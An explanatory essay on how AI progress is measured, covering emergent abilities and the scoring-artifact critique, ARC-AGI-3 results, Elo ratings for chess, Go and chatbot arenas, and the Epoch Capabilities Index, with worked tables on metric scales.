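*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Several of its examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved almost none of the problems, even as their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For Google's LaMDA models, the same jump came at 68 billion. Models began to succeed at another test, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, at about the same sizes.

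Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden gains. If only a perfect answer earns credit, a model can improve for a long time without scoring any points. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and it rose even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought scoring couldn't be the full explanation, because some multiple-choice tests showed jumps too.

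### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a researcher's choice of metric can make smooth improvement across a model family look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

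| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 percentage points to the score on whole ten-token answers, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32. Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter, because a model with a 0.001 chance of a perfect answer will most likely score zero on a hundred questions. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.

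"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the theory that sudden gains come from scoring that requires every token of an answer to be correct. It used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the theory predicts.

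For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work from published results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could replace the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

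They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the photographs reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they received credit only for classifying a whole series of characters correctly.

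These experiments show that a steep curve is weak evidence of an abrupt change in a model, but not that ability grows smoothly. In the ten-token example, p and p¹⁰ rank all models in the same order, so they are equally good as ordinal measures. Counting wrong tokens gives a gentler curve, but nobody has shown that equal reductions in wrong tokens are equal improvements in arithmetic. The emergence score used to screen the BIG-Bench metrics also needs an interval scale, because it divides the total rise in a series by the size of a typical step.

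The multiple-choice metric has a different defect, which is that it discards information. A model that gives the right option a probability of 5% and one that gives it 24% both fail the question if they give another option a higher probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the general case with a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and a benchmark that records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result goes from 0 to 1 in one step. The continuous measure is better than the benchmark here because it preserves the differences between models on the same side of the threshold.

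### When only the whole answer counts

The all-or-nothing score is the right one for many purposes. If a model copies ten-digit account numbers with 99% accuracy per digit, about one payment in ten goes to the wrong account, and getting the other nine digits right doesn't help the sender. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

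"Mirage" is therefore too strong a word for many of these cases. When per-step reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.99, the share of ten-step jobs that a model completes rises from 3% to 90%, and someone who needs completed jobs will notice a sudden change. The theory does weaken the claim that such changes are unpredictable. An analyst who measures reliability on single steps can predict the rise in completed jobs while the completion rate is still near zero.

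### Thresholds that other metrics don't remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including the exam questions of MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores improved gradually.

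The threshold remained on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but this wasn't progress on the task. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence on one at random averages a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that rates all four equally likely scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve while the model learns nothing about the answers. On both exams, the score stayed at or above 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The same effect may explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

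A flat stretch followed by a rise is a more robust finding than a steep curve, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the flat stretch flat. The steepness of the rise still depends on the scale, and Du and colleagues describe the rise as gradual. Their evidence therefore supports a threshold but not a jump. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

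Some thresholds follow from the structure of a network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot remove that threshold, but a result on one artificial task doesn't explain why the BIG-Bench scores jumped. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary. Any one of these breaks could be an artifact of the measure's scale, but it would be a strange coincidence if all the artifacts appeared at the same point.

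### Luck and prediction

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks succeeding and the others mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained a single network at each size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a jump, depending on the seeds.

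Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the largest loss on any token, which is a continuous metric. They also found them in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers in 80 different random ways and retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10% there were two clusters, and above 20% all copies scored around chance or better. Much of this jump came from learning to use the answer format.

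Showing a true jump requires evidence about possible systems, and the nearly empty range between the clusters is evidence of that kind. So far, this evidence comes from small or partly reset models.

The random seed also affects when a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten seeds at each size of Pythia, an open family of language models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The same ability could appear at very different points in training, though larger models acquired abilities earlier on average.

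The timing of a capability's emergence can vary randomly between training runs and still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and looked for an early sign of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The networks acquired induction in almost the same order as they had earlier formed a component that attends to the previous token (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning time was about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, this sign gave a false alarm in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. A rule that combined the sign with other parts of the induction mechanism gave no false alarms.

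The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes emergent abilities as a striking effect of scale but says researchers dispute whether they appear suddenly. The most defensible position is that steep curves often result from how benchmarks are scored, but some thresholds and clusters are real.

### Model size and calendar time

The graphs in this dispute plot performance against model size, training compute, loss or training steps, while takeoff is about change over calendar time. OpenAI presented the GPT-3 models together in 2020, so the steep rise in arithmetic performance from the small versions to the large ones did not happen over time.

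An analyst needs to know how fast the training compute of the largest models is growing to work out how long a gain that comes with more compute will take. Suppose a score climbs from near zero to near its maximum over a tenfold increase in training compute. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the climb takes about 20 months. If a developer increases compute tenfold between two releases, users see the whole climb on the day of the second release. A new training method could produce the same climb with no increase in compute.

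Language models can take years to cross a threshold on a benchmark. In Word in Context, a model must tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance in 2020, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the problem. In 2022 Google's PaLM beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the training compute. Wei and colleagues' graph bends sharply between these two results, but the models were about two years apart.

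### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly in calendar time. The test is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. Players see a coloured grid and get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The main scores for AI come from 55 games that are not public.

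When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on the standard test setup. It draws on the technical report, on ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and, for the last row, on Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

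| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 0.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second gain is more than seven times the first in percentage points, but both gains are 3.0 in log-odds. Whether the results show a burst of progress in the summer of 2026 therefore depends on the scale.

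There is no special reason to treat either column as the right one. Log-odds are natural for a chance of success, but an ARC-AGI-3 score is neither that nor a share of games won. For each completed level, the scorer divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model used and squares the result. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more. A score of 70.3% could mean that a model finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline in about 70% of the games and scored zero in the rest. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize inefficient play more heavily, which is reasonable but doesn't show that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability.

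### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark has a floor effect when even its easiest tasks are too hard to separate weak systems, and a ceiling effect when even its hardest tasks are too easy to separate strong ones. Near either end of the score range, large differences in ability can produce tiny differences in score.

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 are near the floor of the scale. In a game with five levels, the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight, so completing it at the human baseline in one of the 55 games adds 0.12% to the total. The gap between the best and worst leading models in March, 0.50% against 0.10%, equals about three of these first levels. In log-odds, the gap is 1.6, more than four times the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Log-odds stretch the scale near zero, which magnifies the effect of luck as well as ability. A score given only as "under 1%" also provides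 no definite starting point, because 1% is −4.6 in log-odds and 0% has no finite value.

At the other end of the scale, a score of 100% has no finite log-odds either. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on an adapted setup, on which the GPT-6 models had already scored 99.95%. The gain is 0.05 percentage points, or infinite in log-odds, and neither number is informative. The scoring rule gives no extra credit to a model that beats the human baseline by more than 15% on a level, and no game can contribute more than 100%. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. For GPT-6.2 Astra on the 25 public games, the figure was 64.1%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). If the two sets of games are comparable, the newer model needed about a quarter fewer actions, but scores were already too close to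 100% to show much of that improvement.

### The test setup

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to the test setup raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

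A widely shared comparison in September set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the first score came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. The new model contributed more than the adapted setup in percentage points, but less in log-odds. On the standard setup, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 percentage points, or 3.0 in log-odds. Giving GPT-6 Astra the adapted setup, at the same maximum reasoning effort, raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 36 percentage points, or 3.7 in log-odds.

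### Which claims about the rise survive

The five OpenAI models on the standard setup rank in the same order on every scale, and their passage times are also the same. OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in 55 days, between 9 July and 2 September 2026. This was very fast compared with earlier benchmarks in the series. On ARC-AGI-1, the winning competition score took four years to rise from about 20% to 53.5%. The tests differ, however, so the comparison doesn't establish that AI progress itself sped up.

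The claim that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the adapted setup also holds, because that baseline is fixed. The model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capability. The release was sudden, but the foundation's own data show that systems can score between the old and new results. With less reasoning effort, the same model scored 17.5%, 38.6%, 54.8% and 59.3% on the standard setup. These scores are evidence against a step-function change if the term means a jump that skipped the levels in between.

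ARC-AGI-3 scores can't establish that progress accelerated over the summer or slowed after September, because the benchmark doesn't provide an interval scale, on which equal differences in score would represent equal differences in ability. A rise from 0.43% to 62.7% also doesn't mean that the newer model is 146 times as able.

Even the order is reliable only for these games. The technical report argues that leading models had absorbed data from the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct number codes for the colours in a puzzle although the prompt never mentioned them. The foundation tries to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, but developers could still train on games of the same kind. Higher scores also don't guarantee a more useful model. Mowshowitz reports that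 most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, partly because the model was bad at working out what users wanted.

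## Elo ratings in chess, Go and chatbot comparisons

A benchmark score depends on which tasks the designers chose and how they scored them. In a two-player game, nobody has to choose the tasks, because the players are tested against each other. Chess federations rank their members using Arpad Elo's rating system, and researchers have used it to rate chess programs, Go programs and, more recently, chatbots. A gap between two Elo ratings corresponds to a definite chance of winning, so the ratings are closer to an interval scale than most measures of AI. They also cover one of the best-known examples of sudden progress in AI, the arrival of Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2015.

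### Strengths and ratings

The mathematics behind Elo ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a positive number s, the player's strength, and sets A's chance of beating B at

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A's odds of winning are therefore s_A/s_B. A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four. The rating is a logarithm of the strength:

R = 400·log₁₀(s) + constant.

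The difference between two Elo ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated side wins. Each 100 points of lead therefore multiplies those odds by about 1.78, and each 400 points multiplies them by 10.

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

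Chess counts a draw as half a win, so the last column shows the average score per game for chess. Organisers usually update ratings after each game by adding K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. If K is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes these updates as a running fit of the Bradley-Terry model and notes that item response theory uses the same formula with a test question in place of the opponent.

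Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the predicted odds. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale of winning odds, on which zero means always losing. Ratings form an interval scale because their additive constant and the factor of 400 are conventions. Both statements hold only if the model fits the results.

Even a perfect fit doesn't settle whether progress is linear or exponential. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises in a straight line while its strength grows by a third each year. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) grants that ratings and strengths predict exactly the same chess results, but prefers ratings because chess officials adopted them long before this dispute about the shape of AI progress and divided players into classes 200 points wide. This argument is weak because it shows only that players find ratings convenient.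 Chess federations never had to decide whether the step from beginner to club player is as large as the step from master to grandmaster.

Elo ratings can still register a change of pace. If a rating starts to climb twice as fast, the growth rate of strength has doubled, so the rate rises by the same factor on both scales.

### Testing the model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B at odds of 2 and B beats C at odds of 3, A must beat C at odds of 6, or about 86% of the time. The model also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Anyone with enough games can test the model by calculating the odds for a third pairing from the first two and comparing them with the results. The test is worth doing because the fitting procedure produces a rating for every player whether or not the model holds.

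*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament that DeepMind ran to rate AlphaGo, in which Elo's prediction clearly failed for one pairing. Two of the entrants were incomplete versions of AlphaGo. One was its policy network alone, a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The other looked ahead but lacked the policy network. The version that looked ahead won 80% of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, and Crazy Stone won 92% of its games against the policy network. Under Elo, the odds multiply, and 4 times 11.5 is 46, so the version that looked ahead should have won 98% of its games against the policy network. It won 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 67%.

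The Elo model predicted results much better for two later versions of AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rated AlphaGo Zero 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which implies that Zero should win 87% of their games, and Zero won 89 games in a match of 100. These two versions shared most of their design, while the policy network and the searching program played in very different ways. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that ratings are least reliable when a new kind of system arrives, which is also when people most want to know how big the advance is.

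Large gaps are hard to measure even when the Elo model holds. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Against a single opponent, that record would imply a lead of about 1,080 points, and one more defeat would cut the lead to about 960. DeepMind therefore also arranged games in which the older programs received four free moves. AlphaGo won 77% of these handicap games against Crazy Stone, which implies a lead of 210 points over the handicapped program, compared with 364 in the fitted ratings. Errors of 100 points or more are therefore likely in the comparisons between AlphaGo and its predecessors.

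### Chess programs

Chess programs took about half a century to cross the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start to 1957, when a program was rated around 800, the level of a human beginner, though the early figures are poorly sourced. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human had achieved by 2020, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. TechSpot puts the current version of Stockfish, the leading program, at around 3653.

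Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that the best chess program improved fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by 50 Elo points a year. At that rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every two and a half years.

Faster computers account for part of the rise. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other, varying only how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and fewer above 2000. One more level required a computer about six times as fast, so in that range each doubling of speed added nearly 80 points. Better software accounts for much of the rest. Grace found that a 2006 version of Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later version on equal hardware.

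The effects of faster hardware and better software are hard to separate in the largest jump in the chess record. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated programs since the 1980s, moved to much faster computers, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. A new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the combined jump four years ahead of the earlier trend. Two other rating lists also jumped sharply around then without changing their hardware, so some of the advance was real.

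Ratings can also change when the programs don't. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one of those other lists lost around 200 points at once, probably because the organisers had adjusted their method. Such an adjustment shifts all the ratings by the same amount, so the gaps between programs stay the same, but a graph of the best rating over time shows a false drop. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, ratings from different lists, or from separate pools of humans and programs, are comparable only if someone has linked them through shared players.

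### Draws and perfect play

Chess has a ceiling because nobody can play better than perfectly. Princeton CITP estimates how close a program is to that ceiling from how often it makes mistakes. If a program errs on 1% of its moves, errors are independent and a game lasts 50 moves, it plays about 60% of its games without a mistake. Against a perfect opponent, it would at worst draw those games and lose the rest, for an average score of 0.30, which corresponds to a deficit of 145 Elo points.

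| Share of moves that are errors | Games without an error | Largest possible deficit against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 145 points |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 17 points |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 2 points |

A program that errs on one move in a thousand can gain at most 17 more points against a perfect opponent by eliminating its mistakes. Rating differences between strong programs are compressed in the same way. If two programs draw 98 games out of 100 and the better one wins the other two, its rating lead is only 7 points. Testers can get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side, but the size of the lead then depends on which positions they pick.

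Princeton CITP cited research that put perfect play at an Elo rating of around 3600 and predicted that ratings would level off within a few years of 2018. Stockfish's rating of 3653 doesn't refute this, since the two figures may come from scales with different zero points. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel doubts that any player or program will ever get much beyond 4000. Wherever the ceiling is, ratings that flatten near it aren't evidence that research has slowed. Even a dramatic improvement in chess programs today would barely raise their ratings.

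### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs improved unevenly for decades. In the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, programs played strong young humans and received free moves to even the odds. The handicap they needed fell by a bit under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three. Later, the program Zen gained close to one dan (an amateur rank) a year between 2009 and 2013. One dan corresponds to about 230 Elo points in the relevant range.

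In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games of a match. Silver and colleagues rated the version that ran on many machines at 3140 and the single-machine version at 2890. They rated Crazy Stone at 1929 and Zen at 1888. The larger version was 1211 points ahead of Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament, a lead equal to a little over five years of progress at one dan a year. But progress had slowed after 2013, and if the trend was half a dan a year, AlphaGo was ten or eleven years ahead of it. AI Impacts sets its threshold for a discontinuity at ten years of progress, so AlphaGo counts as one only if the slower trend is used.

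Part of the gap came from hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors (CPUs), while the large AlphaGo used 1,202 of them and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), which are better suited to neural networks. Silver and colleagues also measured how AlphaGo's rating changed with its hardware:

| CPUs | GPUs | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 |
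| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1,239 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about one dan stronger than Crazy Stone, so by this comparison hardware explains almost four fifths of the 1,211-point gap. But a second GPU added 557 points, while the next six added only 152. This suggests that a single GPU held back a program built to use several.

Grace reports that doubling computation added roughly 100 points to earlier Go programs, with diminishing returns. Moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to AlphaGo's 1,202 would be slightly more than five doublings, worth at most about 520 points. That would leave a gap of around 690 points, or three years of progress at one dan a year. This ignores AlphaGo's GPUs, which Crazy Stone could not use. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that better methods gave AlphaGo a substantial lead, probably closer to three dan than to one.

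The money and labour behind AlphaGo are harder to adjust for. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, and training the networks took 50 GPUs about four weeks. Nobody has measured how many rating points an extra researcher or a larger training budget would have added to Crazy Stone, so there is no way to subtract their effect. Adjusting for hardware and spending makes sense when asking whether methods improved suddenly, but not when the concern is being surprised by a powerful system, because a sudden rise in spending can cause the surprise.

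The following two years are stronger evidence of a change of pace. AlphaGo Zero reached 5185 in 2017, about 2,040 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. The best Go program had improved by about 1,000 points a year, more than four times as fast as Zen had. More hardware during play cannot explain this, because AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the 2015 version needed 176 GPUs. The exact factor depends on the Bradley-Terry model holding across a wide range of ratings, but even with errors of a few hundred points, the new pace would be faster than the old one.

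### Was AlphaGo a jump?

The same programs look very different on different scales. The next table gives each program's rating, its strength relative to Crazy Stone, and the chance of beating Fan Hui (rated 2908) that its rating implies.

| Program | Rating | Strength | Implied chance of beating Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 1929 | 1 | 0.4% |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3140 | about 1,070 | 79% |
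| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5185 | about 140 million | over 99.99% |

AlphaGo is about five years ahead of a trend of one dan a year, and converting ratings to strengths doesn't change that, because the trend becomes a 3.8-fold increase in strength each year. Strength grew exponentially before AlphaGo, so a straight line is the wrong trend. A line through the strengths of the last year before AlphaGo would put it some 1,450 years ahead.

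The win rate against professionals makes AlphaGo's arrival look even more abrupt. No program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full-sized board before AlphaGo won eight of its ten games (five formal, five informal) against Fan Hui. Earlier programs had improved for years without winning any such games, so the win rate did not register their progress, just as all-or-nothing scoring on a benchmark can miss gradual improvement. The win rate does not register later progress either. After AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, the rate could rise no further, although AlphaGo Zero went on to beat Master easily.

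Progress looks least sudden when measured by passage time, the number of years programs took to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had reached by 1987, to the level of the best humans in 2017. That was faster than chess, which took about 49 years, but hardly sudden. The last part of the range went by very quickly, though. The best programs outside DeepMind still played at a strong amateur level in 2015, and AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. The best chess programs were at a similar level, with ratings of around 2000, in about 1980, and didn't pass the best human rating until 2006. The two starting points match only roughly, but the difference between 2 years and 26 is large enough to allow for that.

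Versions of AlphaGo with less hardware or missing parts had ratings between those of Crazy Stone and the full program, such as 2077, 2181, 2416 and 2564. AlphaGo was therefore not a jump in the strict sense, because systems could occupy the levels in between. The best Go programs went from strong amateur to world champion in about two years, whatever scale is used to measure their strength. The claim that their progress sped up requires an interval scale. Elo ratings are approximately one, and the speed-up was large enough to remain after allowing for their errors.

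### Chatbots with users as judges

Chatbot arenas use the same mathematics to rate chatbots. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a dataset of more than 140,000 such comparisons. The votes are treated as game results, and the Bradley-Terry model is used to convert them into ratings. Unlike a chess result, which is determined by the rules, a vote depends on who is voting and what they asked.

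A change in the mix of prompts can change the ratings even when the models stay the same. Suppose users prefer model A to model B on 70% of programming prompts and 45% of all other prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are about programming, A wins half of the votes and the two models have equal ratings. If the share of programming prompts rises to three fifths, A wins 60% and leads by 70 points. Replacing old models with new ones can have a similar effect when the odds are not consistent across opponents. The ratings of two chatbots measured two years apart may therefore reflect success at different tasks, even if the operators hold the zero of the scale fixed.

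Easy prompts narrow the rating gaps between chatbots, much as draws do in chess. If two models answer 90% of prompts equally well, users split their votes evenly on those prompts. A model that wins every vote on the other 10% gets 55% overall, which gives it a lead of 35 points. The stronger model might be able to do things that the other cannot do at all, but few users ask for them.

Users also reward style. A longer answer with headings and bullet points may win votes without being more accurate. Since 2024 the operators have offered ratings that correct for this by adding terms for length and formatting to the model, so that

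log-odds that A wins = (ability of A − ability of B) + b × (difference in style).

The data determine b, and the adjusted rating estimates how A would do against B if their answers had the same length and format. This correction is sensible, but it does not distinguish longer answers that won because they were thorough from those that won because they only appeared to be.

Selective submission also inflates ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good variants each receive a rating with a typical error of 10 points, the top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. The operators replied that a developer who chooses to submit fewer variants isn't being treated unfairly. Fresh votes after release would remove the lucky 20 points, but not any real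 advantage from choosing the variant that best suits the site's users, which may not be the most capable one.

Users' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each user is consistent. For example, a third of users might rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even split in each pairing. Real disagreements among users are unlikely to be this symmetrical, but milder versions would make the gaps between ratings depend on which models are compared.

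Arena ratings are useful for learning which chatbot a site's users prefer. They are a poor basis for claims about the pace of progress, because a change in the slope of the ratings could come from the voters, the prompts or the developers' selection of variants.

### Contests and other work

Even ideal ratings would measure only how reliably one player beats another. Two sprinters who average 10.0 and 10.1 seconds over 100 metres differ in average speed by 1%. If each runner's time typically varies by 0.03 seconds, the faster one wins about 99% of races and leads by roughly 800 Elo points. If their times vary by 0.1 seconds, the faster one wins 76% of races and leads by 200 points. The rating gap is four times as large in the first case because the runners are more consistent.

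An Elo rating measures how often a system beats its rivals, so it cannot establish how much more the system gets done when nobody is competing with it. A program that writes better code than its rival in 99 comparisons out of 100 might save its users hours or seconds, and the rating would be the same in either case. Similarly, a runner who is a tenth of a second faster can win a race but delivers a parcel only a tenth of a second sooner, and most work is more like delivering a parcel than running a race. This problem hardly arises in chess and Go, where being good at the game largely means winning it. Ratings also suit uses of AI in which a small advantage wins the whole prize, such as bidding against another firm or attacking a defended computer network.

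## The 2024 speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Outside contests, evidence about AI progress still comes mostly from benchmarks, each of which measures only a narrow range of ability between its floor and its ceiling. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models too far apart in ability for any single benchmark. Epoch finds that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This shows that the pace of progress nearly doubled only if the index is an interval scale, on which a point represents the same gain in capability at every level. Whether it is depends on how Epoch converts benchmark scores into points.

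### From benchmark scores to index points

The method comes from item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

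Here C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a chance of success. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4.

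| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
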